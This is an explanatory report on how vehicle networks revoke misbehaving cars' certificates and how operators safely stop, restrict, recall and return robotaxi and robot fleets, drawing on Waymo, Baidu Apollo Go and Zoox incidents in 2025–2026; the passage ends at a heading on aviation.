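Many trips are too short for slow delivery of revocation lists to work. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) cites an average commute of 46 minutes a day and notes that a full list can take longer to arrive than the trip lasts. The paper's scheme sends each car only the entries relevant to its region and the length of its trip. In tests, it reached 95 per cent of vehicles in an area 15 kilometres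 square within 15 seconds, more than 40 times faster than the best earlier method, while using at most 25 kilobytes a second. *Token-based Vehicular Security System (TVSS)* (2024) describes a similar scheme, in which roadside units keep the full list and give passing cars a short local one. In its tests, the data needed for revocation fell 13-fold.

Even 15 seconds can be too long on a fast road. If radios reach 300 metres and two cars approach each other at 30 metres a second each, they are in range for ten seconds. A car without the latest list would meet and pass the offender before the list arrived. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) concludes that better detection can't fully make up for this delay, because behavioural checks may miss an attacker whose invented cars move plausibly. It argues for changes to the credential system, such as shorter certificate lifetimes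 or faster delivery of lists.

A fault shared by many cars would add more entries to the revocation list than isolated breakdowns do. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes, and suggest that cars with little memory keep only the entries that matter most to them. If a bad update made 100,000 cars send wrong positions, a car with the minimum storage could hold only a tenth of the entries. Revoking the authority that issued all their certificates would be quicker, but it would also exclude any healthy cars with certificates from that authority.

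### Self-revocation and quick expiry

A car could instead delete its own credentials on command. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines one such scheme, REWIRE. When enough vehicles have reported a pseudonym, the revocation authority broadcasts a signed order to revoke it. A protected component in the offending car recognises that the pseudonym belongs to that car, deletes all the car's pseudonyms and sends a confirmation. Other cars don't need a revocation list, and the authority doesn't have to identify the offender.

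Whitefield and colleagues checked two versions of REWIRE with software that searches for ways to break a protocol, and found a flaw in each. In the simpler version, a car could escape revocation by changing its pseudonym before the order arrived. The other version fixed this but let an attacker forge the confirmation, so the authority could believe that a car had stopped transmitting when it hadn't. The researchers then designed a third version that passed all their checks. In those checks, they assumed that the protected component never leaks its keys and can't ignore an order. If a broken receiver kept the order from arriving, the authority would at least know from the missing confirmation that it needed to use another method.

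With short-lived certificates, cars must renew their credentials often, so the authority can exclude a car by refusing to renew them and doesn't need a revocation list. Brecht and colleagues rejected this approach because most cars couldn't count on frequent connections. That objection applies less to robotaxis, which already need a regular link to their operator. *CATS* (2025), a proposal for vehicles that share sensor data, limits pseudonym certificates to 24 hours and writes a trust rating into each one. If the rating changes, the authority revokes any certificates still valid and issues new ones. Without early revocation, a car could keep sending trusted messages for up to a day after the authority refused to renew its certificates.

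Tesei and colleagues also describe a scheme by Verheul and others that needs less data. The car stores its certificates in advance but can't use them until it receives short activation codes. An authority can exclude the car by withholding its next code, though the car stays trusted until its current code expires.

### Voting and false accusation

A central authority takes time to gather reports and reach a decision. Neighbouring cars could act faster by voting, for instance by ignoring any car that four of them report as faulty. The vote's reliability then depends on each neighbour's error rate and on whether their errors are independent.

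Suppose a healthy car has ten neighbours, four accusations are enough to exclude it, and each honest neighbour wrongly accuses it 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least four accusations is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose some of the ten neighbours collude and always accuse the car:

| Colluding neighbours | Honest mistakes still needed | Chance of wrongful exclusion |
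|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1 of 7 | 30% |
| 4 | None | 100% |

With three colluders, one mistake by any of the seven honest neighbours is enough to cause a wrongful exclusion. The chance that all seven judge correctly is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, so the chance of wrongful exclusion is about 30 per cent.

Even a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongful exclusion means that about one car loses its credentials every day, without any collusion, if 1,000 healthy cars each face one such vote a day. If all ten neighbours run the same software and always err together, the chance rises to the full 5 per cent.

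A higher threshold better protects innocent vehicles. If seven accusations are needed and three neighbours collude, four of the seven honest neighbours would also have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.02 per cent. But colluders can also protect a real offender by staying silent. If each honest neighbour recognises an offender 90 per cent of the time, the seven honest neighbours will meet a threshold of four accusations in 99.7 per cent of cases, but a threshold of seven in only 48 per cent.

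The vote must also count cars rather than certificates. Otherwise, one compromised car with 20 valid pseudonyms could supply all four accusations. CATS gives each vehicle a separate long-term identity certificate for voting. In the SCMS, the linkage query could in principle show whether several accusations came from one device.

Requiring evidence is a better safeguard against collusion than raising the threshold. A colluder can't forge another car's signature, so if a report includes a signed message with an impossible speed, the authority can verify the report without trusting the reporter. But if the accusation relies on the reporter's own camera or radar, a wrong or invented reading is much harder to disprove. ETSI's standard allows both kinds of report.

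A wrongly accused car may also have trouble rejoining the network. The SCMS cannot undo a revocation, so the owner must have the car's communications device wiped and enrolled again as if it were new. Khodaei and Papadimitratos object that some faults are temporary and some accusations false, and their scheme allows the authority to exclude a car only until someone resolves the problem.

### Deployment in Europe and the United States

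Tesei and colleagues surveyed European standards in 2020 and found no method for revoking a vehicle's certificates. Authorities could only refuse to issue new ones. Because a car could load three months of certificates in advance, a misbehaving car might stay trusted for that long. It could send more than three million messages in that time if it sent ten a second and was driven for an hour a day.

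That finding is now partly out of date. ETSI has standardised the content and delivery of misbehaviour reports, and published tests for them in *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024). Its report format includes a module from a US standard for reporting faulty safety messages, so Europe and the US share part of their technical basis. *EU CCMS Security Policy*, an undated summary from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems, lists the revocation of vehicle certificates among the matters EU policy governs.

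Rules for revocation don't guarantee that other cars learn of a revocation in time. According to ETSI's January 2026 standard, the requirements for the reporting system are still to come in a future version of the EU certificate policy. The version it cites dates from 2018. The European Commission publishes the certificates and trust lists for the European system on a website that it still called a pilot in July 2026. Europe therefore has a standard way to report a faulty vehicle, but there is much less evidence that it can exclude one quickly.

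Researchers have also criticised the European standards. Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, traced several security and privacy gaps to inconsistent specifications. Yoshizawa and Preneel (2022) criticised the ETSI reporting standard in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken*. ETSI has since revised the standard.

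In the United States, the Department of Transportation proposed in January 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle radio in new light vehicles. A year later, Brecht and colleagues described the SCMS as moving from research to a proof of concept, with pilot projects to follow. The system's structure has carried over into plans for commercial use. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, sets out a certificate policy with separate registration, linkage and misbehaviour authorities and a body that signs revocation lists. Such a policy defines who may revoke a certificate, but contains little about how many cars check the list or how soon they receive it.

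### A revoked vehicle keeps moving

Revocation causes other cars to reject a vehicle's messages, but it doesn't affect the engine, steering or brakes, so the vehicle can keep driving. Rejecting the messages may be enough if the only fault is in the vehicle's radio or position data, because the danger came from the false messages. But if the vehicle is also steering into the wrong lane, revocation does nothing to prevent a collision.

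Revocation can remove a useful warning. Suppose a lorry has a faulty speed sensor but reports its position correctly. After revocation, a car approaching a blind bend ignores all the lorry's messages, including its accurate position, and must rely on its driver or its own sensors to detect the lorry. A sensible system would therefore also tell the lorry's driver or operator about the fault, so that they can repair the sensor or bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

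## How to stop a faulty machine without creating a new danger

Revoking a vehicle's certificates doesn't stop it, so the operator also needs a safe way to bring it to a halt. A stop command needs to specify where the machine should stop, how quickly, and which parts must keep working. A car needs power for its steering and brakes until it reaches the kerb, and for its hazard lights and passenger phone once it's there. Cutting power to all of these at once would leave an unlit car in the road, with people inside who can't call for help.

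Engineers call a machine fail-safe if losing power makes it safe, and fail-operational if it must keep working, perhaps at reduced speed, until it reaches a safe place. Whether a machine can safely lose power depends as much on its location as on its design. A robotaxi can safely lose all power when parked at its depot, but not while driving in a fast lane.

### A warehouse robot, a car and a drone

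A warehouse robot on a level floor is the easiest of the three to stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes the machine under power and cuts the power once it has stopped, and category 2 brakes it but leaves the power on. ISO 3691-4 requires driverless industrial trucks to have emergency stops, which must be category 0 or 1 under ISO 13850. A robot carrying a tall load may tip it onto someone if it halts abruptly, so category 1 suits it better. On a ramp, a robot without power could roll away unless springs apply its brakes when the power goes off.

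A car at 100 km/h needs several seconds of working steering and brakes to stop safely. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car must slow down with its hazard lights on, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, it takes seven seconds and 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A car stopped in its lane may be hit by traffic still doing 100 km/h, so a shoulder or an exit is better if the car can reach one. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to take over, also require a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop.

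A multicopter drone stays up only while its motors run. If they cut out 50 metres above a crowd, the drone hits someone about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. A faulty drone should therefore fly to a clear landing spot if it can, or come down under a parachute. The EU's technical rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost radio link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people below. For some classes, the pilot must also be able to force the drone down by a means separate from its flight controls. Forcing a runaway drone down makes sense when it is over an empty field and heading for a crowd. EU law avoids part of the problem by banning drones in its lowest-risk category from flying over assemblies of people.

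### How an automated vehicle reaches a safe stop

A minimal risk condition is usually a stop in a safe place, but the definition in SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, doesn't specify a location. A car that stops in its lane can meet that definition and still block an ambulance.

Suppose a robotaxi's main camera fails on an urban expressway. The software first has to recognise that the car can't finish its trip and work out what it can still do, such as steer and detect obstacles by radar. It then picks the best stopping place within reach, such as an exit or the shoulder, and stops in the current lane only if it finds nothing better. The car signals, slows down and moves over while checking for traffic. Once it has stopped, it holds its brakes, turns on its hazard lights and alerts the operator, who talks to the passengers and sends help. The car shouldn't move again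 until the operator knows that the way is clear. Moving again can do more harm than the original fault, as happened when a Cruise robotaxi moved after a collision in 2023.

The car must be able to start this sequence by itself, since it may have lost contact with everyone else. Remote workers can also intervene, but they usually don't steer. When a Waymo car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote team, which gives advice but doesn't take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The EU's 2022 rules likewise leave the driving to the car.

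Police and firefighters can phone the operator's hotline or, under the California law AB 1777, have the operator keep its cars out of a geofence, a digital boundary around an emergency. Both depend on the operator responding quickly. A stop command that police could send straight to the cars would be faster, but anyone who stole access to it could halt every car in a city, and an authorised user could halt them in the wrong places.

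If the connection fails, a car with working sensors and brakes can use its own map and sensors to drive to a suitable place instead of stopping on the spot. This matters more for a fleet than for a single car, because a network failure can cut off hundreds of cars at once, and a rule to halt on losing contact would stop them all wherever they were. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), China's June 2026 draft of a mandatory national standard requires the car's own system to act sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote workers.

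### When requests outnumber remote workers

A working connection is of little use if nobody is free to answer. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cars and 50 remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, which makes 30,000 seconds of work. The 50 workers have 180,000 seconds between them in that hour, so they are busy 17 per cent of the time and almost no car waits for an answer.

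Now suppose a power cut makes every car need help after each five minutes of driving. Each worker can deal with two requests a minute, so all 50 can deal with 100. The time from one answer to the next is then:

1,000 cars ÷ 100 answers a minute = 10 minutes

A car drives for five of those ten minutes and stands still for the other five. It waits four and a half minutes for a worker, and the check takes the last half-minute. At any moment, about 500 cars are standing in the street. The table gives results for some other combinations.

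| Cars | Workers | Driving time between requests | Worker's time per request | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | About an hour | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 15 minutes | 750 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | Just over 30 seconds | About 90 |
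| 500 | 50 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | Just over 30 seconds | Just under 50 |

A serious queue forms when each car needs help more than once every nine and a half minutes of driving. Beyond that point, small changes have large effects. If traffic jams lengthen each request to a minute, the number of stopped cars rises from 500 to 750. Doubling the staff to 100 would almost clear the queue, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only 8 per cent of the time. Taking half the cars off the road works nearly as well and costs only the lost fares, provided the operator does it before the cars are stuck.

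### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

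City supervisors questioned the company at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Chinmay Jain, one of Waymo's product directors, told them the cars had coped with the early stages of the outage, but the requests piled up as it continued into the evening. Waymo's data, which The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing, showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two stoppages per car. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate car.

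People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had told the state's utilities commission in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". A 40-minute wait for an ambulance can be fatal, even though three is a small number next to 1,593.

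The emergency hotline slowed down too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* also reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline as well. Firefighters therefore had a slower way to report stuck cars just when cars were getting stuck. Mayor Daniel Lurie got a response by phoning Waymo's chief executive and asking for the cars to come off the road at once, but dispatchers can't use that procedure.

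Waymo could have withdrawn its cars sooner. It didn't immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its practice was to get riders to their destinations, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Eventually the company suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The order of recovery can matter because one car may block another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that this happened with some of the robotaxis, so freeing one might first require moving another. A system that treats each car as independent may handle this badly.

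Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the overloaded hotline and the late withdrawal. But the cars' software also generated the requests, and Waymo's main remedy changes how the cars behave. The company can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact a remote worker.

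In the queue example, this remedy would return the fleet to nearly normal conditions. But it also removes a human check at junctions where the signals have failed, so the cars' decisions have to be good enough without it. The remedy helps only in emergencies that Waymo has recognised and prepared for. An earthquake that blocked streets with rubble would raise different questions, which people would again have to answer.

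Extra staff would help in more kinds of emergency. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the hearing, the company described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it wouldn't give the ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires, and urged Waymo to build a workforce that can expand in an emergency.

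### The Wuhan stoppage

Most of the cars in San Francisco kept moving between stops, but in Wuhan, on 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped and stayed where they were. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that calls to the police began at 8.57 p.m. and put the city's Apollo Go fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, and Carscoops (2026) reported as many as 200. Several collisions followed, though police reported no injuries.

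HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* describes a passenger named Lu whose car stopped in the middle of an elevated road, with lorries passing fast on both sides. Nobody answered when he pressed the SOS button, and calls from the rear screen cut off. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he still didn't dare get out. Police and a company driver reached him at about 11 p.m. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), got through on the SOS button within seconds, opened the door and left. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* also reported that the doors worked, but that was little help to people surrounded by heavy traffic.

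Police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding, and the press has since reported two explanations that are more specific. 凤凰网科技 states, without naming a source, that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* relays a report, credited to Nikkei Asia and Reuters, that a preliminary investigation blamed Baidu's engineers. The engineers allegedly wanted to collect data and ordered cars to stop where they were. Carscoops attributes this claim to a single unnamed source.

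Neither explanation is well established. Customer service told passengers that the network was at fault, which fits the first explanation, but the staff may not have known the cause. Lu's car later moved to the shoulder by itself, so its motor and steering evidently worked. This suggests it could have gone there to begin with, whether it had lost its connection or received an order to stop.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars halted because they lost contact, they needed a better fallback, which China's draft standard would require. If engineers ordered the stop, that standard might not have helped, since the connection was working and the cars did as instructed. Baidu would need to control who can send such an order and to how many cars, and the cars would need to respond to "stop" by finding a safe place first. Testing the order on one parked car before sending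 it to cars in traffic would also have revealed the problem.

Regulators acted before publishing a cause for the Baidu outage. China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles in April, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Companies couldn't add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped, but rivals kept their existing services running. Regulators also told local governments to carry out full reviews and improve safety monitoring. After the industry review ended in late June, some cities gradually began issuing licences again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

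A Wuhan transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. By early September, passengers could again hail Apollo Go cars in some outer districts, but FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't explained what had gone wrong or what it had changed. Other operators therefore can't tell whether to check how their cars respond to a lost connection or to check which of their engineers can stop the fleet.

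## Restricting a whole fleet and returning it to service

After stopping one faulty member, the operator must decide what to do with the rest, usually before anyone knows the cause. It can isolate that member and let the others keep operating, narrow the whole fleet's operating domain, roll back the software, or ground the fleet.

### What each choice costs

Isolating a single robot disrupts service the least. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, withdrawing one reduces the day's deliveries by 20 out of 20,000. But it doesn't protect people from the other 999 robots if they have the same fault.

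Narrowing the operating domain preserves most of the service if the operator can predict where or when the fault will appear. If temporary barriers stand on one street in 50, closing those streets to the robots might mean 400 fewer deliveries a day. The robots would still meet any barrier the operator didn't know about. A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing California's freeways could change the routes, length and cost of robotaxi rides. The detours put more cars on city streets, and US freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

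A rollback can take effect within hours, but it removes the newer version's other improvements, including security fixes. It also works only if the older version didn't have the fault. Waymo's school-bus filing with NHTSA limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025, so an earlier version without the defect probably existed. The company's construction-zone filing gives production dates going back to March 2022, which left it no obvious version to return to.

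Grounding the whole fleet is the only choice that works when vehicles share a fault whose cause and trigger are both unknown. It stops the whole service, and the harm may go beyond lost fares. A drone fleet that carries blood to remote hospitals, for example, has no quick substitute.

A recall is a legal declaration of a defect and does not have to take any vehicle off the road. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a recall even if the manufacturer has already repaired every vehicle. Waymo filed that recall in May 2025, about five months after its cars had received the software fix.

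*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes rules that let the DMV restrict or suspend the permit of an operator whose cars enter a closed emergency zone. With a restriction, the DMV can bar a fleet from part of its operating domain without stopping it altogether.

### When the replacement may be more dangerous

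If an operator grounds its robotaxis, many passengers will travel with a human driver instead. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

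If those figures are right, Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100, so giving all those miles to human drivers would add 82. Grounding the fleet would reduce the total only if a fault common to the fleet made Waymo's rate of injury crashes more than five times as high. For serious injuries, the rate would have to be 20 times as high. The real thresholds are lower because some passengers would take a train or stay at home.

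Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Many of the miles come from versions that no longer run, and a single release can introduce a fault that didn't exist when those miles were driven. Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. That is a stricter standard than reducing injuries, which an operator could do and still lose the public's trust.

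Some outside evidence supports Waymo's claim that it is improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal crash reports and found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles of human driving.

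An average over all roads is also weak evidence about one kind of road. Waymo began carrying the public on California freeways only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on city streets. The figures are therefore a fair argument against grounding the whole fleet over a freeway fault, but a poor one against barring the cars from freeways, because they could still run on the streets where they drove most of those miles. The figures also don't account for who is at risk, which matters because a road crew working behind cones gets no benefit from the ride.

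### How many failures point to a common fault

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet installs an update overnight, and past experience suggests a 10 per cent chance that it introduces a common fault. Without the fault, the operator expects 0.05 robots a day to roll off the kerb, or one every 20 days. With it, the operator expects two a day, as in the earlier example of the misread barriers.

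If failures occur independently, the chance of a day without any is e^−m, where m is the number expected. The chance of at least one is then:

with a common fault: 1 − e^−2 ≈ 0.865

without one: 1 − e^−0.05 ≈ 0.049

Bayes' rule weights each of these by how likely the explanation was beforehand. After a day with at least one failure, the probability of a common fault is:

(0.1 × 0.865) ÷ (0.1 × 0.865 + 0.9 × 0.049) ≈ 0.66

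The table repeats the calculation for other days, and for an operator that starts with an estimate of 1 per cent.

| Failures in the day | Probability of a common fault, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| At least one | 66% | 15% |
| At least two | 98% | 83% |
| At least three | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The starting estimate matters a great deal after one failure but hardly at all after three. "At least one" also includes days with two or more failures. If the day ends with exactly one failure, the probability is only 39 per cent.

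An operator can act before it is sure. If it is 39 per cent confident in its suspicion, it should expect about 0.8 robots to roll into traffic the next day if it changes nothing, which is 16 times the normal number. That justifies closing the streets with barriers while engineers read the failed robot's logs. Grounding the fleet would be safer still, but the engineers would then have to find the cause from records and tests, because there would be no more failures to confirm or weaken the suspicion.

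The calculation overstates the evidence when failures share a location. If three robots roll into traffic at one badly placed barrier, the barrier may have caused all three failures, and human drivers may have made the same mistake there. Three failures in different districts are much harder to attribute to a local cause.

Once engineers trace a failure to the software, the number of incidents hardly matters in deciding whether to restrict the whole fleet. On 20 June 2026, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard, and a remote worker guided it out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox searched for similar events and found none. It still recalled all 105 of its cars because any of them might have missed the smoke, and it had installed new software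 on them by 15 July.

### A same-day restriction after a flood

Waymo also acted on a single failure. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit and drove in at reduced speed. Waymo's filing with NHTSA shows that the car had detected the water. The mistake was therefore in its response, which other cars with the same software would share, so one event was enough reason to act.

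That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep the whole fleet off faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars, all of which already had the restriction. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) adds that the company suspended its service in San Antonio and later returned its cars to the streets there without customers.

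The restriction gave Waymo time to work on a repair but didn't fix the software. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that weather data and maps hadn't kept every car away from water. A flash flood can cover a street that no forecast identified, and a car that still drives into water is then as dangerous as it was before the restriction.

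### Construction zones and a repair that didn't hold

Freeway construction zones are harder to avoid than floods because crews open and close lanes from one night to the next. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures and how they respond to them.

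That didn't prevent seven cars from driving between cones in the Bay Area on 18 May. A list of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it doesn't help the car recognise a row of cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger travelling home from San Mateo that month, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up through the roadworks and police chased it.

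On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June, it decided to recall 3,871 cars. In its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, it promised only better performance around construction zones. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone.

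Remote assistance is a weak safeguard on a freeway. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a big problem at 70 mph, when a car has fractions of a second to respond. A car at that speed covers nearly a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a remote worker will seldom be quick enough to keep it out of a construction zone, though they can help it leave.

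Waymo returned its cars to freeways gradually. It began resuming freeway operations in June, while some cars were still waiting for the new software. It started reopening freeway trips to the public in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval.

The entries resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a light-hearted account of the later recall, places eight of the 11 between 1 October and 6 November and the other three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in a "traffic break". According to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis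 Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, the patrol was making room for someone to clear debris, and the human drivers stayed behind it. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the remedy may well not have covered a traffic break on an open freeway.

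The California DMV's freeway ban took effect on 11 November and covered driverless testing too. The agency called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, Kelety reported, though it continued testing with specialists at the wheel. The public learned of the ban on 17 November.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called them recurring and noted that they had come after corrective action. The dates support the DMV, as Waymo's cars made 11 known entries in the 40 days to 9 November and at least 13 in the 38 days to 18 May. These counts don't show whether the repair helped, because the cars may have passed many more closures correctly in the autumn than in the spring, and Waymo's filings don't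 give those numbers. After the repair, the cars still shared a fault that could send three of them into the same roadworks.

Rivers reported that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering its whole driverless fleet. One was for closed freeway lanes, and because its remedy wasn't finished, the cars had to stay off freeways. The other was for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In a crash on 8 May, a car had stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then driven into another vehicle. According to The Straits Times, Waymo completed the update for that fault on 6 November, six months after the crash. Hawkins told KJZZ that updates for the problems behind the freeway ban had already gone out, but he may have been thinking of the update for police-directed junctions, since The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on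 the closed-lane remedy.

### School buses and the inquiry into a fix

The school-bus fault came from an improvement to how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do, released in August 2025. The cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. The filing with NHTSA dates the first known event to 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing why their cars were passing more school buses.

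NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue an urgent update outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its filing doesn't mention reverting to the earlier software, though doing so would probably have removed the behaviour sooner.

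The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes that school year. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the cars may not yet have received their update. In a letter that Government Technology quoted, the district complained that the updates were not working as intended or quickly enough. It asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading. That would have narrowed the domain by time of day, and Waymo would have lost a few hours' service in one city. Waymo's cars were still encountering school buses in Austin after the repair, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating an incident that occurred there on 12 January 2026.

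NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into violations after the repair covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is some evidence of progress, since the same behaviour led to 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. But schools were closed for the summer during part of that period, and a car gets a citation only if somebody sees or films the violation. Waymo's own recordings of every encounter with a stopped school bus would be much better evidence.

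### Two fleet-wide actions in aviation

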